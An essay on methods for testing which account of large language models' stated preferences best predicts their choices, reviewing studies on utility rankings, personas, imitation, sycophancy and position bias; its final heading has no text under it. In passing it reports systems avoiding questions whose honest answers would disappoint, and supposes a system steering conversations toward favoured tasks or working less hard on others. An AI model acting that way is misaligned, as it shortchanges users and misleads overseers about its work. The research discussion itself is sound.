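# Testing which account of an AI system's stated preferences best predicts its choices

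## What is being compared, and the ideas needed to compare it

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, express preferences. When a user asks a model which of two tasks it would rather do, or which of two outcomes is better, it usually picks one, and over many questions its picks form patterns. Researchers explain these patterns in different ways. The model may have a stable ranking of its own, or its developers may have trained the answers into it. It may be playing a character who has those tastes, or repeating what people tend to say. Or the wording of the question may have produced the answer. A researcher can turn each explanation into a formula that predicts choices, then compare the formulas on choices not used to build them.

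Suppose a user asks a system whether it would rather write a poem or format a spreadsheet, and it says the poem. Later the user offers both tasks and tells it to do one of them, and it writes the poem. This choice is some evidence of a disposition, but hardly any evidence of where the disposition comes from. The system would make the same choice if it had a fixed ranking with poems above spreadsheets, if its training had rewarded lively writing, if its default character had literary tastes, if it had absorbed the many human complaints about spreadsheets in its training text, or if it habitually took whichever option came first.

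Further choices can distinguish these explanations. If the user names the spreadsheet first, the habit of taking the first option predicts that the system will switch from the poem to the spreadsheet, while the fixed ranking still predicts the poem. If the user tells the system to play a meticulous accountant, the explanation from character predicts the switch, and the fixed ranking again predicts the poem. Systems normally generate text with some randomness and may switch by chance, so a single choice is weak evidence. Hundreds of choices, varied so that the explanations make different predictions, can provide much stronger evidence.

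Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, resolved an ambiguity of this kind with a simulated money game. They trained copies of the AI system Qwen3-32B on invented documents about the people who use AI chatbots. Some copies read that users mostly help others, and some read that users mostly exploit others. Each copy then started with $10 and decided how much to send to another player. The amount sent was tripled, and the other player could return part of it or nothing. Copies that had read about exploitative users sent $0.08 to a person with a record of returning very little. Either distrust of people or reluctance to part with money could explain that. When the researchers kept the same record but let a random device decide the return, the same copies sent $7.19, so reluctance to part with money cannot be the main reason. A second system, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, showed a smaller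 difference in the same direction, sending $1.5 when the person decided the return and $3.5 when the device did.

### The terms

The AI industry calls a program such as Claude a model, and statisticians use the same word for a formula fitted to data. Comparing explanations involves both, so here *system* means the AI under test and *model* means the statistical formula, except in titles and in the phrase "language model".

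A *preference* is a disposition to choose one thing over another. A system that reliably chooses poems has a preference for them, whether or not choosing them feels like anything. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing applied to AI, similarly treats personality and values as regular patterns in a system's answers.

A *stated preference* is what a system says it prefers, such as when it says it would rather write a poem. A *revealed preference* is what its choices imply when they have consequences within the test. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 systems by having each name its choice on the first line of its response and then start on the chosen task. In one experiment, the systems chose between a shorter and a longer batch of the same work, such as 20 or 40 numbers to convert to Roman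 numerals, or 20 or 40 crossword clues to write. They chose the shorter batch more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative. Output length was matched between the two kinds of work, so a dislike of long answers does not explain the difference.

Researchers draw the line between stated and revealed preferences in different places. Economists devised the distinction for people, and Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied it to language models by comparing the principles a system endorses in the abstract with its decisions in concrete scenarios, such as a runaway trolley that it supposedly controls. Wang and colleagues object that such a scenario is still hypothetical, because the answer has no consequences. The objection seems right, though their own design assumes that having to do a task affects a system's choice in something like the way money affects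 a human subject's. The distinction is still useful, because what a system says about itself can be a poor guide to its choices. In *The Quine Test* (2026), ten systems wrote descriptions of themselves. Putting a description in other systems' prompts did not, on average, bring their choices closer to those of the system that wrote it. Even the systems that wrote the descriptions moved away from their usual choices after reading their own.

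An *instrument* is a particular question format, such as "Which would you rather do, A or B?" or "Rate each task from 1 to 10." The instrument itself affects the answers. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) examined systems that judge which of two responses is better. It reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the response labelled B 61.2% of the time and GPT-5.1 did so 53.1% of the time, which it counts as position bias.

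An *account* is an explanation specific enough to write down as a choice model. One example is "The system picks the task that a human rater would call more helpful, and nothing else matters", because raters can score the tasks and the higher score gives the predicted choice. "Training made it that way" is too vague to be an account, because it is compatible with any choice.

A *choice model* is the formula itself, which gives the probability of each option being chosen. Most choice models in this field work through *utilities*, numbers assigned to the options so that higher-valued options win more often. Say that the poem has a utility of 2 and the spreadsheet a utility of 1. A widely used choice model, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, gives the probability of the poem as

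e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73.

The model's prediction depends only on the gap between the two numbers. If the numbers are equal, it predicts an even split, and if the poem's number is higher by 2, it predicts that the poem will be chosen about 88% of the time.

A *persona* is a character with its own attitudes, which a system adopts by default or on instruction. Most chatbots default to a helpful assistant, but a user can replace it with another persona, such as the accountant in the earlier example. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, estimated utilities for the same tasks under the default assistant and under an "evil" persona. The two sets had a correlation of −0.146, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Using the assistant's utilities to predict the evil persona's would therefore have been slightly worse than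 guessing.

### Why old choices are a poor test

Ten tasks make 45 pairs. A model with a separate probability for each pair can reproduce every rate at which a system chose one task over another. A model with one utility per task has far fewer numbers to adjust and will miss some of the 45 rates, but if the system does have a ranking, the model can predict pairs that the researcher left out. A model that derives the utilities from features of the tasks, such as how creative they are and how long they take, may fit the old choices worst of all, but it is the only one of the three that can predict choices involving an eleventh task.

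Verbal explanations have the same weakness as the table of 45 probabilities. Someone who attributes choices to a persona can add a trait or an exception after every surprise, so the explanation always fits past choices. Some of those traits describe chance fluctuations that won't recur in new data. Researchers therefore set aside some of the choices, called the *held-out choices*, fit each model to the rest, and score it on how well it predicts the held-out ones. *Automated Concept Discovery*, for instance, fitted its model to 80% of a judging system's choices and scored it on the other 20%.

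How much the held-out choices differ from the old ones also matters. Gilg and colleagues predicted utilities from a system's internal activity while it read each task. For Qwen-3.5-122B, the predictions for new tasks correlated with the measured utilities at 0.943, and at 0.872 when the new tasks came from a topic absent from the fitting. That is still high, and the correlation would have dropped much further for an account that works only on tasks similar to the old ones.

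None of this penalizes complexity itself. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) compared a single ranking with a much more flexible model, a mixture of several rankings, on the choices of seven systems. The mixture predicted held-out choices better, so its extra flexibility had captured a recurring pattern.

Held-out choices can't distinguish between two accounts that make the same predictions on every task in the test. If every creative task is also short, "prefers creative work" and "prefers short work" predict the same choices, and collecting more choices from the same test won't separate them. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) has this problem with strongly correlated features, since a feature may contribute to an option's success or may merely accompany whatever does.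 Wang and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their task labels. The way to fix it is to choose tasks on which the accounts make different predictions, before fitting a model.

### Consistency, prediction and mechanism

Discussions of AI preferences often conflate three questions: whether a system's preferences are consistent, which account predicts them, and whether that account describes what happens inside the system. Answering one does not necessarily answer the others.

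In choice theory, preferences are consistent if they are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent, and transitive if preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C. When both conditions hold, the options can be put in a single ranking and given utilities that match it. Chawla and colleagues found violations of transitivity in a test where the system had to say which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but then strongly chose the old woman over the athlete, so no single ranking fits all three choices.

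Inconsistent choices can still be easy to predict. A system that always takes the first option contradicts itself whenever the order changes, but a one-line model predicts everything it does. Answers can also be consistent while their cause remains unknown. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 rated its own sentiment very consistently across repeated interviews. In those assessments, Mythos 5.1 most often raised the concern that its positive answers might be there only because of its training. Repeating the interview cannot resolve that concern, since a trained answer would be just as consistent as any other.

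An account can predict a system's choices without describing the mechanism that produces them. Chawla and colleagues say that their systems behave "as if" they followed the rankings, and make no claim about the systems' workings. Gilg and colleagues found a direction in the internal activity of Gemma-3-27B (a pattern that they could add or subtract) that tracked how much the system favoured a task. A separate program that read only the text of the tasks predicted these preferences less well, which suggests that the direction carries more than the tasks' subject matter. The system chose a task with a probability of about 0.99 when they added the pattern to that task and subtracted it from the other task in the pair, and about 0.01 when they reversed the signs. This is good evidence that something like this pattern drives the system's choices, but it doesn't show where the pattern came from.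 Either assistant training or the imitation of people could have produced it.

### What depends on the answer

Developers already act on reported preferences. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to interviewing its systems before retiring them and recording their preferences, without promising to follow them. After Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked in a pilot interview for more support for users attached to a retiring system, Anthropic published a support page for them. It went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the system expressed an interest in sharing its "musings", staff suggested a blog, and the company gave it one after it agreed. Anthropic calls such interviews an imperfect way to elicit preferences, because context can bias the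 replies. If the wording account is right about this case, the blog satisfies a wish that the interview helped to create. If the system would have asked for something similar under many wordings and in many settings, there is better reason to think the blog satisfies a preference that didn't depend on the interview.

Welfare researchers face the same issue. *Some promising research directions in AI welfare*, an essay from the research group Eleos AI, separates the question of whether a system's welfare counts from the question of what would be good for it if it did, and proposes using preferences to help answer the second. It also suggests that training may give systems very strong preferences for being helpful, harmless and honest, and only weak ones about everything else. If so, the choice of the poem over the spreadsheet would be close to noise. The commentary *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and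 Opus 5.5* warns against treating the system that appears in a welfare interview as the true one, since it may be one aspect among many.

Safety researchers want to predict what a system will choose in situations that nobody has tested. The fixed-ranking account implies that preferences measured in the laboratory will hold in those situations, while the persona account implies that they may change when the persona does. Wang and colleagues mention that a system may steer a conversation towards tasks it favours, or work less hard on the others. Loops in its preferences also make it exploitable. If a purchasing system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, someone who knows this can keep charging it a small fee for each swap until its money runs out.

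### The order of work

With the poem and the spreadsheet as the example, a comparison of accounts goes as follows.

1. Specify each account as a choice model before looking at any data. "It likes poems" becomes a probability for every pair of tasks, in either order and under every persona in the test.
2. Collect choices on which the models disagree. These would include dull poems and interesting spreadsheets.
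3. Check stability by repeating the questions and rewording them. If the poem wins about half the time under every wording, there is no preference between the two for an account to explain.
4. Fit each model to one part of the choices, which means estimating its utilities and whatever other numbers it contains.
5. Predict the choices held back from the fitting, and compare the models' scores.
6. Test elsewhere: with another instrument, on unfamiliar kinds of task, and in ordinary work where nobody has posed a choice.
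7. Intervene if two accounts still predict equally well. One can retrain a copy of the system, as Kumar and colleagues did, or alter its internal activity, as Gilg and colleagues did, and see which account anticipated the change in its choices.

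## Turning rival explanations into models that make different predictions

An explanation of a system's preferences becomes a choice model once it supplies a number for each option. Call that number x. If option A comes first in the question and option B second, a simple model gives the probability that the system picks A as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−[b(x_A − x_B) + c])

Here b measures how strongly x affects the choice, and c measures any bias towards the option listed first. Six accounts of AI preferences fit this form, and they differ in where x comes from. It may be an estimate from the system's other choices, a rater's score for helpfulness, or the share of people who would pick the option. The source of x determines what an account can predict and what could refute it. In the account that attributes choices to the question format, b is zero, so only c affects the choice.

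### A stable ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the main case that language models have their own ranking of outcomes in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed pairs of these to 23 systems and asked which state of the world each system would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They asked most questions ten times, and in both orders. They then estimated an average utility and a spread for every outcome with a Thurstonian model, a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model.

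If a system answered at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a preference loop. In the largest systems, the rate was below 1%. Larger systems also gave more decisive answers. Mazeika and colleagues tested the utilities' predictions on held-out pairs by counting the pairs in which the system usually picked the outcome with the higher utility. This accuracy also rose with scale. They concluded that value systems emerge as language models grow.

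The held-out check covered only new pairs of familiar outcomes. It also recorded only which outcome the system chose more often in each pair, so a 55-to-45 split counted as much as a 99-to-1 split.

More fundamentally, this account is hard to treat as a rival to the others. If a researcher lets x take any value for each option, the estimates can line up with helpfulness scores, human tastes, or anything else that drives the choices. The utility account will therefore match or beat nearly every competitor on familiar options, and its success there is little evidence of where the ranking came from. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger systems resembled one another more closely, and they suggest that the systems' overlapping pre-training data (the mass of text from which a language model first learns) drives the convergence. If so, the ranking is partly inherited from human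 writing.

Only the utility account implies that x stays the same when the user, the persona or the question format changes. Preference loops are evidence against the account, as is a ranking that shifts with any of these changes.

Contradictory answers to two types of question can count against the view that a single set of values explains both. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) shows how to test for such contradictions, although it studies AI systems' judgments of what a person wants, not the systems' own preferences. The systems read a statement of someone's wishes and answered different types of question about flights, apartment rentals or hotel rooms. The hypothesis was that the value of an offer equals the item's worth in dollars minus its price. The judgments failed the test because no single set of dollar values could reproduce the average answers to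 all the questions. A pass would have shown less, since consistent answers can still be wrong about the person.

Later work has narrowed the original claim. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several rankings predicted choices better than a single one, and Gilg and colleagues found that a change of persona wiped out the agreement between rankings. It is also less clear how far the rankings predict behavior beyond paired choices. Mazeika and colleagues found some carry-over into free answers: when asked, for example, which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest systems named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the utilities affect how well a system performs a task. They fitted rankings for 28 combinations of system and subject area, and every one predicted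 more than 85% of its held-out pairs. They then told each system that if its entry won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which was either high or low in that system's ranking. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, offering the higher-ranked outcome had no reliable effect on performance. A ranking can therefore predict held-out pairs well and still describe only a system's answers to one kind of question.

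### Trained helpfulness and harmlessness

Developers train chatbots to be helpful and to avoid doing harm, and a system may prefer only what that training rewarded. This account predicts choices from two scores for each task, one for how much a good response would help the user and one for how much damage it could do. If two tasks have the same scores, the account predicts that the system will choose each about half the time, however else they differ. A reliable preference between two equally useful and equally harmless poems would count against it.

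*Task Preferences*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports pairwise comparisons of 3,600 synthetic tasks. Judged helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty were the strongest predictors of what the company's systems chose. Difficulty is harder for the account to explain. Mythos Preview's choices correlated with difficulty more than those of any other system compared. They were also the first to show a significant positive correlation with agency, meaning that the system favoured complex tasks with room for autonomous exploration. A defender of the account could reply that training also rewards hard, autonomous work. That may be true, but then the account should include difficulty from the start, with a predicted sign.

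Another way to test the account is to see what a system will give up. If only helpfulness and harmlessness mattered to a system, it would not sacrifice either for anything else. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview covers trade-offs between "trained-in values" and interventions for the system's welfare. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that this system was more willing than its predecessors to trade helpfulness for changes focused on its welfare.

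### Twenty systems that had to do the chosen task

Wang and colleagues tested a much wider range of preferences than the system cards do. Their 20 systems came from ten companies and ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In all three experiments, they randomized the order of the options and included a term like c in their model to account for position bias.

The experiment with short and long batches of the same work used three tedious and three creative kinds of task, with batch sizes mostly ranging from 5 versus 10 items to 80 versus 160. Systems chose the short batch more often for tedious work than for creative work, and this gap was larger in more capable systems. The correlation between capability and the gap was 0.83 among systems that always reason before answering and 0.58 among those that never do, though the second result could have been chance. Among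 the reasoning systems, the more capable ones chose both the short batch of tedious work and the long batch of creative work more often.

In another experiment, each system chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers took 180 questions from Quora, in nine categories such as troubleshooting and relationship advice, and added 20 of what they call leisure questions. To make these, they let systems write freely, then used a language model to compose questions that would call for similar texts. Nearly every system preferred the leisure questions, followed by explaining concepts and troubleshooting. Requests for product recommendations and ethical judgments scored poorly with all 20 systems. The top and bottom ratings were typically more than 600 points apart on the Elo scale, where a 600-point gap means that the higher-rated option is chosen 97% of the time.

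The remaining experiment used job assignments from GDPval, a benchmark of real professional work. The researchers cut each response short to save money, but the systems did not know this when they chose. Professional, scientific and technical assignments ranked highest, and real estate, retail and finance scored below average. Systems agreed less about jobs, where the typical correlation between two systems' rankings was 0.5 to 0.6, than about questions, where it was about 0.79.

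Wang and colleagues then estimated the effects of 15 features on the choice between questions, holding the other features constant. Four of these effects, pooled across systems, are relevant to the training account. The last column shows them converted into probabilities.

| Feature of the question | Effect (Elo points) | Chance that a system picks it over an otherwise similar question |
|---|---|---|
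| A response could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| High risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Obscene | −463 | 7% |

The effects of helpfulness and harm have the signs that the training account predicts. Avoiding obscenity fits too, if harmlessness training covers it. The aversion to unwelcome truths is a problem for the account, because developers say they want honest systems, and this aversion is larger than the effect of helpfulness. Wang and colleagues call it covert sycophancy, in which the system avoids questions where honesty would disappoint but doesn't flatter anyone.

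The study also revisits the claim that coherence grows with capability. On the Quora questions, loops became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. Part of this trend comes from weak systems with a strong habit of choosing one position. Without them, the correlation on the questions was −0.60, and on the job assignments it shrank to −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with 13 systems. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures because they consider a loop incoherent whatever causes it. That is fair for measuring coherence, but a habit of answering "A" that fades with capability is not evidence that more capable systems have better-ordered values.

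### Failing to find a training explanation

Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are "emergent", meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. Customers want AI to take over dull work and training often rewards systems for doing it, so an aversion to tedium seems to conflict with commercial incentives. Leisure questions are very different from what most users ask. Training for honest helpfulness should not make a system avoid unwelcome truths, and nothing obvious in training would make it dislike real estate.

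This argument rests on not having found an explanation. Wang and colleagues did not write down a model of what training rewards, fit it to the choices and show that it fit worse than an alternative. The argument's strength therefore depends on how thorough the search was, and for several of the preferences a training explanation isn't hard to construct.

A system that seems averse to tedium could just be avoiding mistakes. The three tedious tasks were sorting words, converting temperatures and converting numbers to Roman numerals, and every item in them has a right answer. The three creative tasks were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms, where no item is strictly wrong. A system whose training punished errors would therefore have a reason to prefer 20 conversions to 40, but no such reason to prefer fewer metaphors. However, capable systems make fewer mistakes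 and yet showed the larger gap, which is evidence against this explanation. Testing dull tasks with no right answer would help to distinguish aversion to tedium from avoidance of mistakes.

The leisure questions have a similar weakness. They were the only questions in their experiment written by a language model, and the same study found that systems prefer well-written questions. They were also based on what systems write when left alone, which varied little. A labelling system classed 336 of 400 free essays as contemplative. If training shaped that style, it may also have shaped the preference, and the experiment would then have measured one disposition twice.

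Wang and colleagues themselves offer a training explanation for covert sycophancy. They note that human raters reward flattery, and the resulting habit may have become covert when developers trained away its open form. If so, the aversion conflicts with what developers intended but not with what training rewarded. "Training objective" can mean either, and the argument for emergence works only if it means what developers intended.

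A fair test would include a predictor for the training explanation. Developers often use a reward model, a program that scores responses roughly as human raters would. A researcher could have a system respond to every task, score the responses with a reward model and use each task's average score as x. If the label "tedious" still improved the predictions once the predictive model included that score, the researcher would have rejected a specific training explanation rather than merely failed to find one. The result would cover only the rewards that the reward model captures.

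Comparing a finished system with its base model, the version that has been through pre-training only, would also help. Wang and colleagues had no base models and list this as a limitation. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports one such comparison. In it, a user message announces a coin toss, assigns one task to heads and another to tails, and breaks off just before the result. In the paper's example, heads meant a probability exercise and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, it systematically favoured the task it prefers, while its base model stayed near even odds.

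Later training evidently produced this effect, which supports the training account in a broad sense. But a good text predictor should give even odds for a fair coin anyway, so the base model may have had preferences that the test could not reveal. Developers also openly train models to be averse to mass poisoning, so the same comparison with dull and creative tasks would test the argument about tedium more directly.

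### An assistant character

Marks and colleagues use the comparison to support a broader theory. They propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, because predicting human text requires it. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short statement of the theory, adds that human-like behaviour is the default, so developers don't have to work to instil it. This would explain why a Claude system running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

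The theory predicts that each training example makes the system more like the sort of character who would respond that way. Training a system to write insecure code without being asked makes it express hostility to people in unrelated conversations, but the hostility does not appear if the same training examples include a request for insecure code. The code is identical in both cases, but it suggests a malicious author only when nobody asked for it. A theory on which training merely strengthens the rewarded behaviour would not predict the difference.

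However, the claim that an AI system plays a character doesn't predict which tasks it will choose until someone specifies what the character would choose. Wang and colleagues count the aversion to tedium as evidence against the persona account, since a helpful assistant should be willing to do dull work. But Marks and colleagues describe the Assistant as having many human traits, and warn that it might come to resent menial labour it never consented to. On their description, an aversion to tedium is what one would expect. The same result can therefore count for or against the persona account, depending on who describes the character, and neither description specifies which tasks the character would choose.

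The way Marks and colleagues treat awkward cases adds to the problem. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it was, answered "No", and then corrected itself, which people seldom do. Marks and colleagues suggest that the language model was trying to portray the Assistant and failing, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. That may well be right. But if human-like behaviour supports the theory and behaviour unlike a human's counts as a flawed performance, almost nothing a system does can count against the theory. They acknowledge that it is often hard to tell whether a behaviour is evidence for the theory, and they leave open how complete the theory is. The coin-toss result is hard to interpret for this reason, because the preference showed up in the user's half of the conversation, where the Assistant was not speaking. One of the three explanations they offer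 is that the character's traits "leak" into other text. That explanation fits any result unless someone says in advance how much leakage to expect.

To test the account, a researcher has to find out what the character would choose without relying on the tested system's ordinary answers. One could give people a fixed description of the Assistant and ask which task it would take, or have a base model continue stories in which such an assistant faces the choice. The share of readers or stories that pick the poem is then x. They may not all pick the same task. A forum post, *llms roleplay characters*, argues that the major companies other than Anthropic put almost no effort into making their assistant a consistent character and left the base model to work out the rest. If readers split evenly between the poem and the spreadsheet, the account predicts an even split from the system too, and a strong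 preference for either task would count against the account.

This account's most distinctive prediction is that if the system is given a different character, its choices should follow what readers expect of that character. If its ranking stayed the same, that would count heavily against the account. The persona experiment by Gilg and colleagues fits this prediction, but it does not show that the system's default choices also come from a character.

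### Imitation of people

A system might also imitate human choices directly, rather than choosing as a particular character would. If so, the share of people who pick each option in a survey should predict the system's choices. If people have a quirk that neither helpfulness nor good reasoning would produce, only this account predicts that the system will share it.

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) built their test around this idea in *Mimicry Without Understanding*. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one study, the systems read that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, along with similar examples. Those people gave up money to get Tenits, so they evidently liked Tenits more. In a companion study, the systems read that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who likes money would choose that way, so the choice doesn't show which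 currency they favour. Other runs swapped the currencies' names.

The systems then chose between a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances and a sure amount in one of the currencies. They took the sure amount more often when it was in the currency that people had chosen, even when that choice was irrelevant. The effect was 0.72 standard deviations in the study with irrelevant choices. For the study with informative choices, the paper gives 0.61 in one place and 0.82 in another, so it is unclear which effect was larger, but they were similar in size. In every run, GPT-4o's explanation wrongly treated the choice of a larger sum as a preference for the currency.

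Imitation was weaker when it cost money. In the study with informative choices, 37.5% of runs followed people's taste when the sure amount was worth as much as the lottery, but 17% did when it was worth half as much. Imitation alone cannot explain this drop, so the account needs a second predictor for the money at stake.

In further studies, the systems read reports of how people bet. Those that read about people who feared losses turned down more bets than those that read about people who sought gains, and it made no difference whether the report covered 10,583 people or 43. Yechiam and Tarabeih also had systems read the abstracts of three papers on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. After an abstract that reported strong loss aversion, GPT-4o weighed losses about 1.79 times as heavily as gains, compared with 1.04 after an abstract that reported almost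 none. However, the prompt told the system to answer using only the information provided, which weakens this result as evidence for imitation, because a system that merely followed the instruction would have done much the same.

The currency studies raise a related doubt, because a prompt that describes people's choices and then asks for the system's own may hint at the answer its writer expects. A system that gives whatever answer seems expected would also pick the popular currency. The studies show that two systems from 2024 copied people's choices when they had just read about them, but not whether systems copy tastes absorbed in pre-training. To test that, one would survey people on the same tasks and compare the results with the system's choices under a prompt that doesn't mention anyone. Wang and colleagues collected no human baseline, and people also avoid tedious work, so imitation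 could explain their results too.

### Pleasing the user

A system that tells users what they want to hear needs some idea of what that is. The predictor for this account is therefore the system's estimate of what the user wants, which a researcher can record before the system chooses or replies. Kumar and colleagues took such a measure from Cheng and colleagues, who traced sycophancy to systems' often unspoken assumptions about the user. The most common assumption was that the user wants validation.

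Kumar and colleagues used 300 requests for advice. Before answering, each copy of their system rated how far the user was seeking validation, was in the right, knew more than others and wanted an objective view. A separate scoring procedure then graded the replies for flattery and evasiveness. Copies that had read about exploitative users were more inclined to think the user wanted validation, yet they were the least sycophantic of all. In the formula, a high x came with a low b. To predict a system's choice, the account therefore has to include a separate estimate of how much the system cares to oblige, as well as what it believes about its user.

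This account is easy to confuse with trained helpfulness, since helping people often pleases them. The two accounts make different predictions when the user changes and the tasks stay the same, because users differ in how much they like spreadsheets even if a rater's score for a spreadsheet's usefulness is fixed. If one user mentions a love of poetry and another complains about it, the pleasing account predicts that the system will switch, so making the same choice for both counts against that account. The system's aversion to unwelcome truths may be an attempt to spare the user or a settled dislike of awkward questions. If the aversion disappears when a user asks for bluntness, that supports the first explanation, while an aversion that persists supports the second.

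### Order, wording and format

Under the remaining account, the choices depend more on how the question is asked than on what the options are. Its predictors are the easiest to collect: the order of the options, their letter labels, the phrasing of the question and whether the system could decline to choose.

Mazeika and colleagues used GPT-4o's utilities to calculate exchange rates between lives in different countries, and concluded that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) challenges this finding, one of their best known, by asking GPT-4o about the same countries in two formats. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o again valued lives in some countries above others. When it could answer "neutral", it consistently valued all lives equally.

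The hierarchy clearly depends on the format, but the format may not have created it. People with a slight bias also tick "neutral" when they can, especially if the bias is embarrassing, and Mazeika and colleagues noted that a system may deny such a preference when asked directly. The neutral answer could equally reflect training to say that all lives are equal. Giving GPT-4o the neutral option on harmless comparisons, where it has no reason to hide anything, would show how readily it chooses that option in general.

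Order effects raise a similar question. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o chose whichever came first. Regardless of order, it chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always choosing the first option as the system's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. In support, they note that the utility model predicts held-out choices better when they average over the two orders.

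A mechanical bias explains both observations just as well. In the formula at the start of this section, the constant c determines the choice whenever the difference in value is smaller than c, and value determines it otherwise. The formula therefore gives "A" in both orders for $3,000 and a consistent choice for $1,000 and $10,000. Averaging over the orders largely cancels c, so it improves the predictions whether or not c expresses indifference. Adding a neutral option could distinguish the two explanations. If "A" means indifference, the system should answer "neutral" on the pairs where it had answered "A" in both orders.

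The example does rule out an account based on surface features alone, because such an account predicts that the amount of money makes no difference. Format is better treated as a component that every choice model needs, and its effect is sometimes large. In the Quora experiment by Wang and colleagues, six of the 20 systems had a position bias strong enough that, between two equally attractive questions, they would pick the one in the favored position about 76% of the time.

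### Fixing the predictors before the choices

The researcher has to collect every value of x before the results are in, so that an account can't gain exceptions afterward. Suppose a user who has fallen behind with her invoices offers a system two tasks, formatting a spreadsheet and writing a poem, in that order. The record made in advance might look like this.

| Account | Source of the prediction | Predicted choice |
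|---|---|---|
| Stable ranking | The system's earlier choices between these and other tasks | Poem |
| Trained helpfulness and harmlessness | Human raters, who find the spreadsheet more useful | Spreadsheet |
| Assistant character | Readers of a fixed description of the Assistant, who are evenly split | Either |
| Imitation of people | A survey in which most people would rather write the poem | Poem |
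| Pleasing the user | An estimate of this user's wishes, recorded before the choice | Spreadsheet |
| Order and format | The spreadsheet comes first | Spreadsheet |

The estimated effect of a question's features on a system's choices can depend on who labels the questions. In their main feature results, Wang and colleagues explain each system's choices using labels that the same system gave to the questions. Whatever makes a system avoid a question may also lead it to label the question "uncomfortable", so the label can seem to explain the choice when both have the same hidden cause. The labels are also partly subjective. Agreement among the 20 systems was 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and feature effects estimated from a system's own labels correlated at only 0.64 with those estimated from the majority's labels.

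Majority labels are an improvement, and Wang and colleagues report them as a check, but a panel of language models is not fully independent of the system under test. The panel members learned from much of the same text and, in this study, shared many of the same preferences. Human raters who have not seen the choices are a safer source for helpfulness, tedium and discomfort. The pleasing account is an exception because it concerns what the system believes about its user, so the system's own estimate is the right predictor. That estimate has to come before the choice, and ideally from a separate conversation, so that stating the belief cannot change the choice.

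## Collecting choices that can separate the accounts

Writing down each account's prediction in advance helps only if the predictions differ, and on ordinary tasks they mostly agree. Tasks that people enjoy also tend to be harmless, they often produce results users want, and a helpful character would gladly take them on. A system's choice of such a task therefore supports every account equally.

Choosing tasks on which usefulness and popularity are less correlated usually takes less work than collecting more choices of the same kind. If their correlation across the tasks is 0.9, a researcher needs about five times as many choices to measure each effect as precisely as if the two were uncorrelated (the factor is 1/(1 − 0.9²), or 5.3).

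### Tasks on which the accounts disagree

A researcher comparing trained helpfulness with imitation of people needs four kinds of task, so that usefulness and enjoyment vary separately.

| | Useful to the user | Useless to the user |
|---|---|---|
| **Most people would enjoy it** | Write a toast for her sister's wedding | Write a limerick that nobody will read |
| **Most people would find it dull** | Format the invoices she must send tonight | Alphabetize a list she is about to delete |

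Both accounts predict that a system will choose the toast over the list, so that choice doesn't distinguish them. Their predictions differ for the limerick and the invoices. If the imitation account gives the limerick a probability of 0.8 and the helpfulness account gives it 0.2, a system that picks the limerick multiplies the odds in favour of imitation by four.

The test also needs pairs that differ only in enjoyment or only in usefulness, because an even split between limericks and invoices could mean that both qualities matter equally or that neither matters. Comparing the toast with the invoices shows the effect of enjoyment, because both are useful, and comparing the toast with the limerick shows the effect of usefulness, because both are enjoyable. Each combination of enjoyment and usefulness also needs many tasks of varied length and subject, since a system might pick this limerick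 because it is short.

Existing collections of tasks rarely fill every cell. For their analysis of question features, Wang and colleagues added 260 synthetic questions to cover missing combinations and dropped features that overlapped strongly with others. Questions written for a study can have peculiarities, so it is safer to spread them over all the cells than to put them only in the empty ones.

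### Varying who benefits

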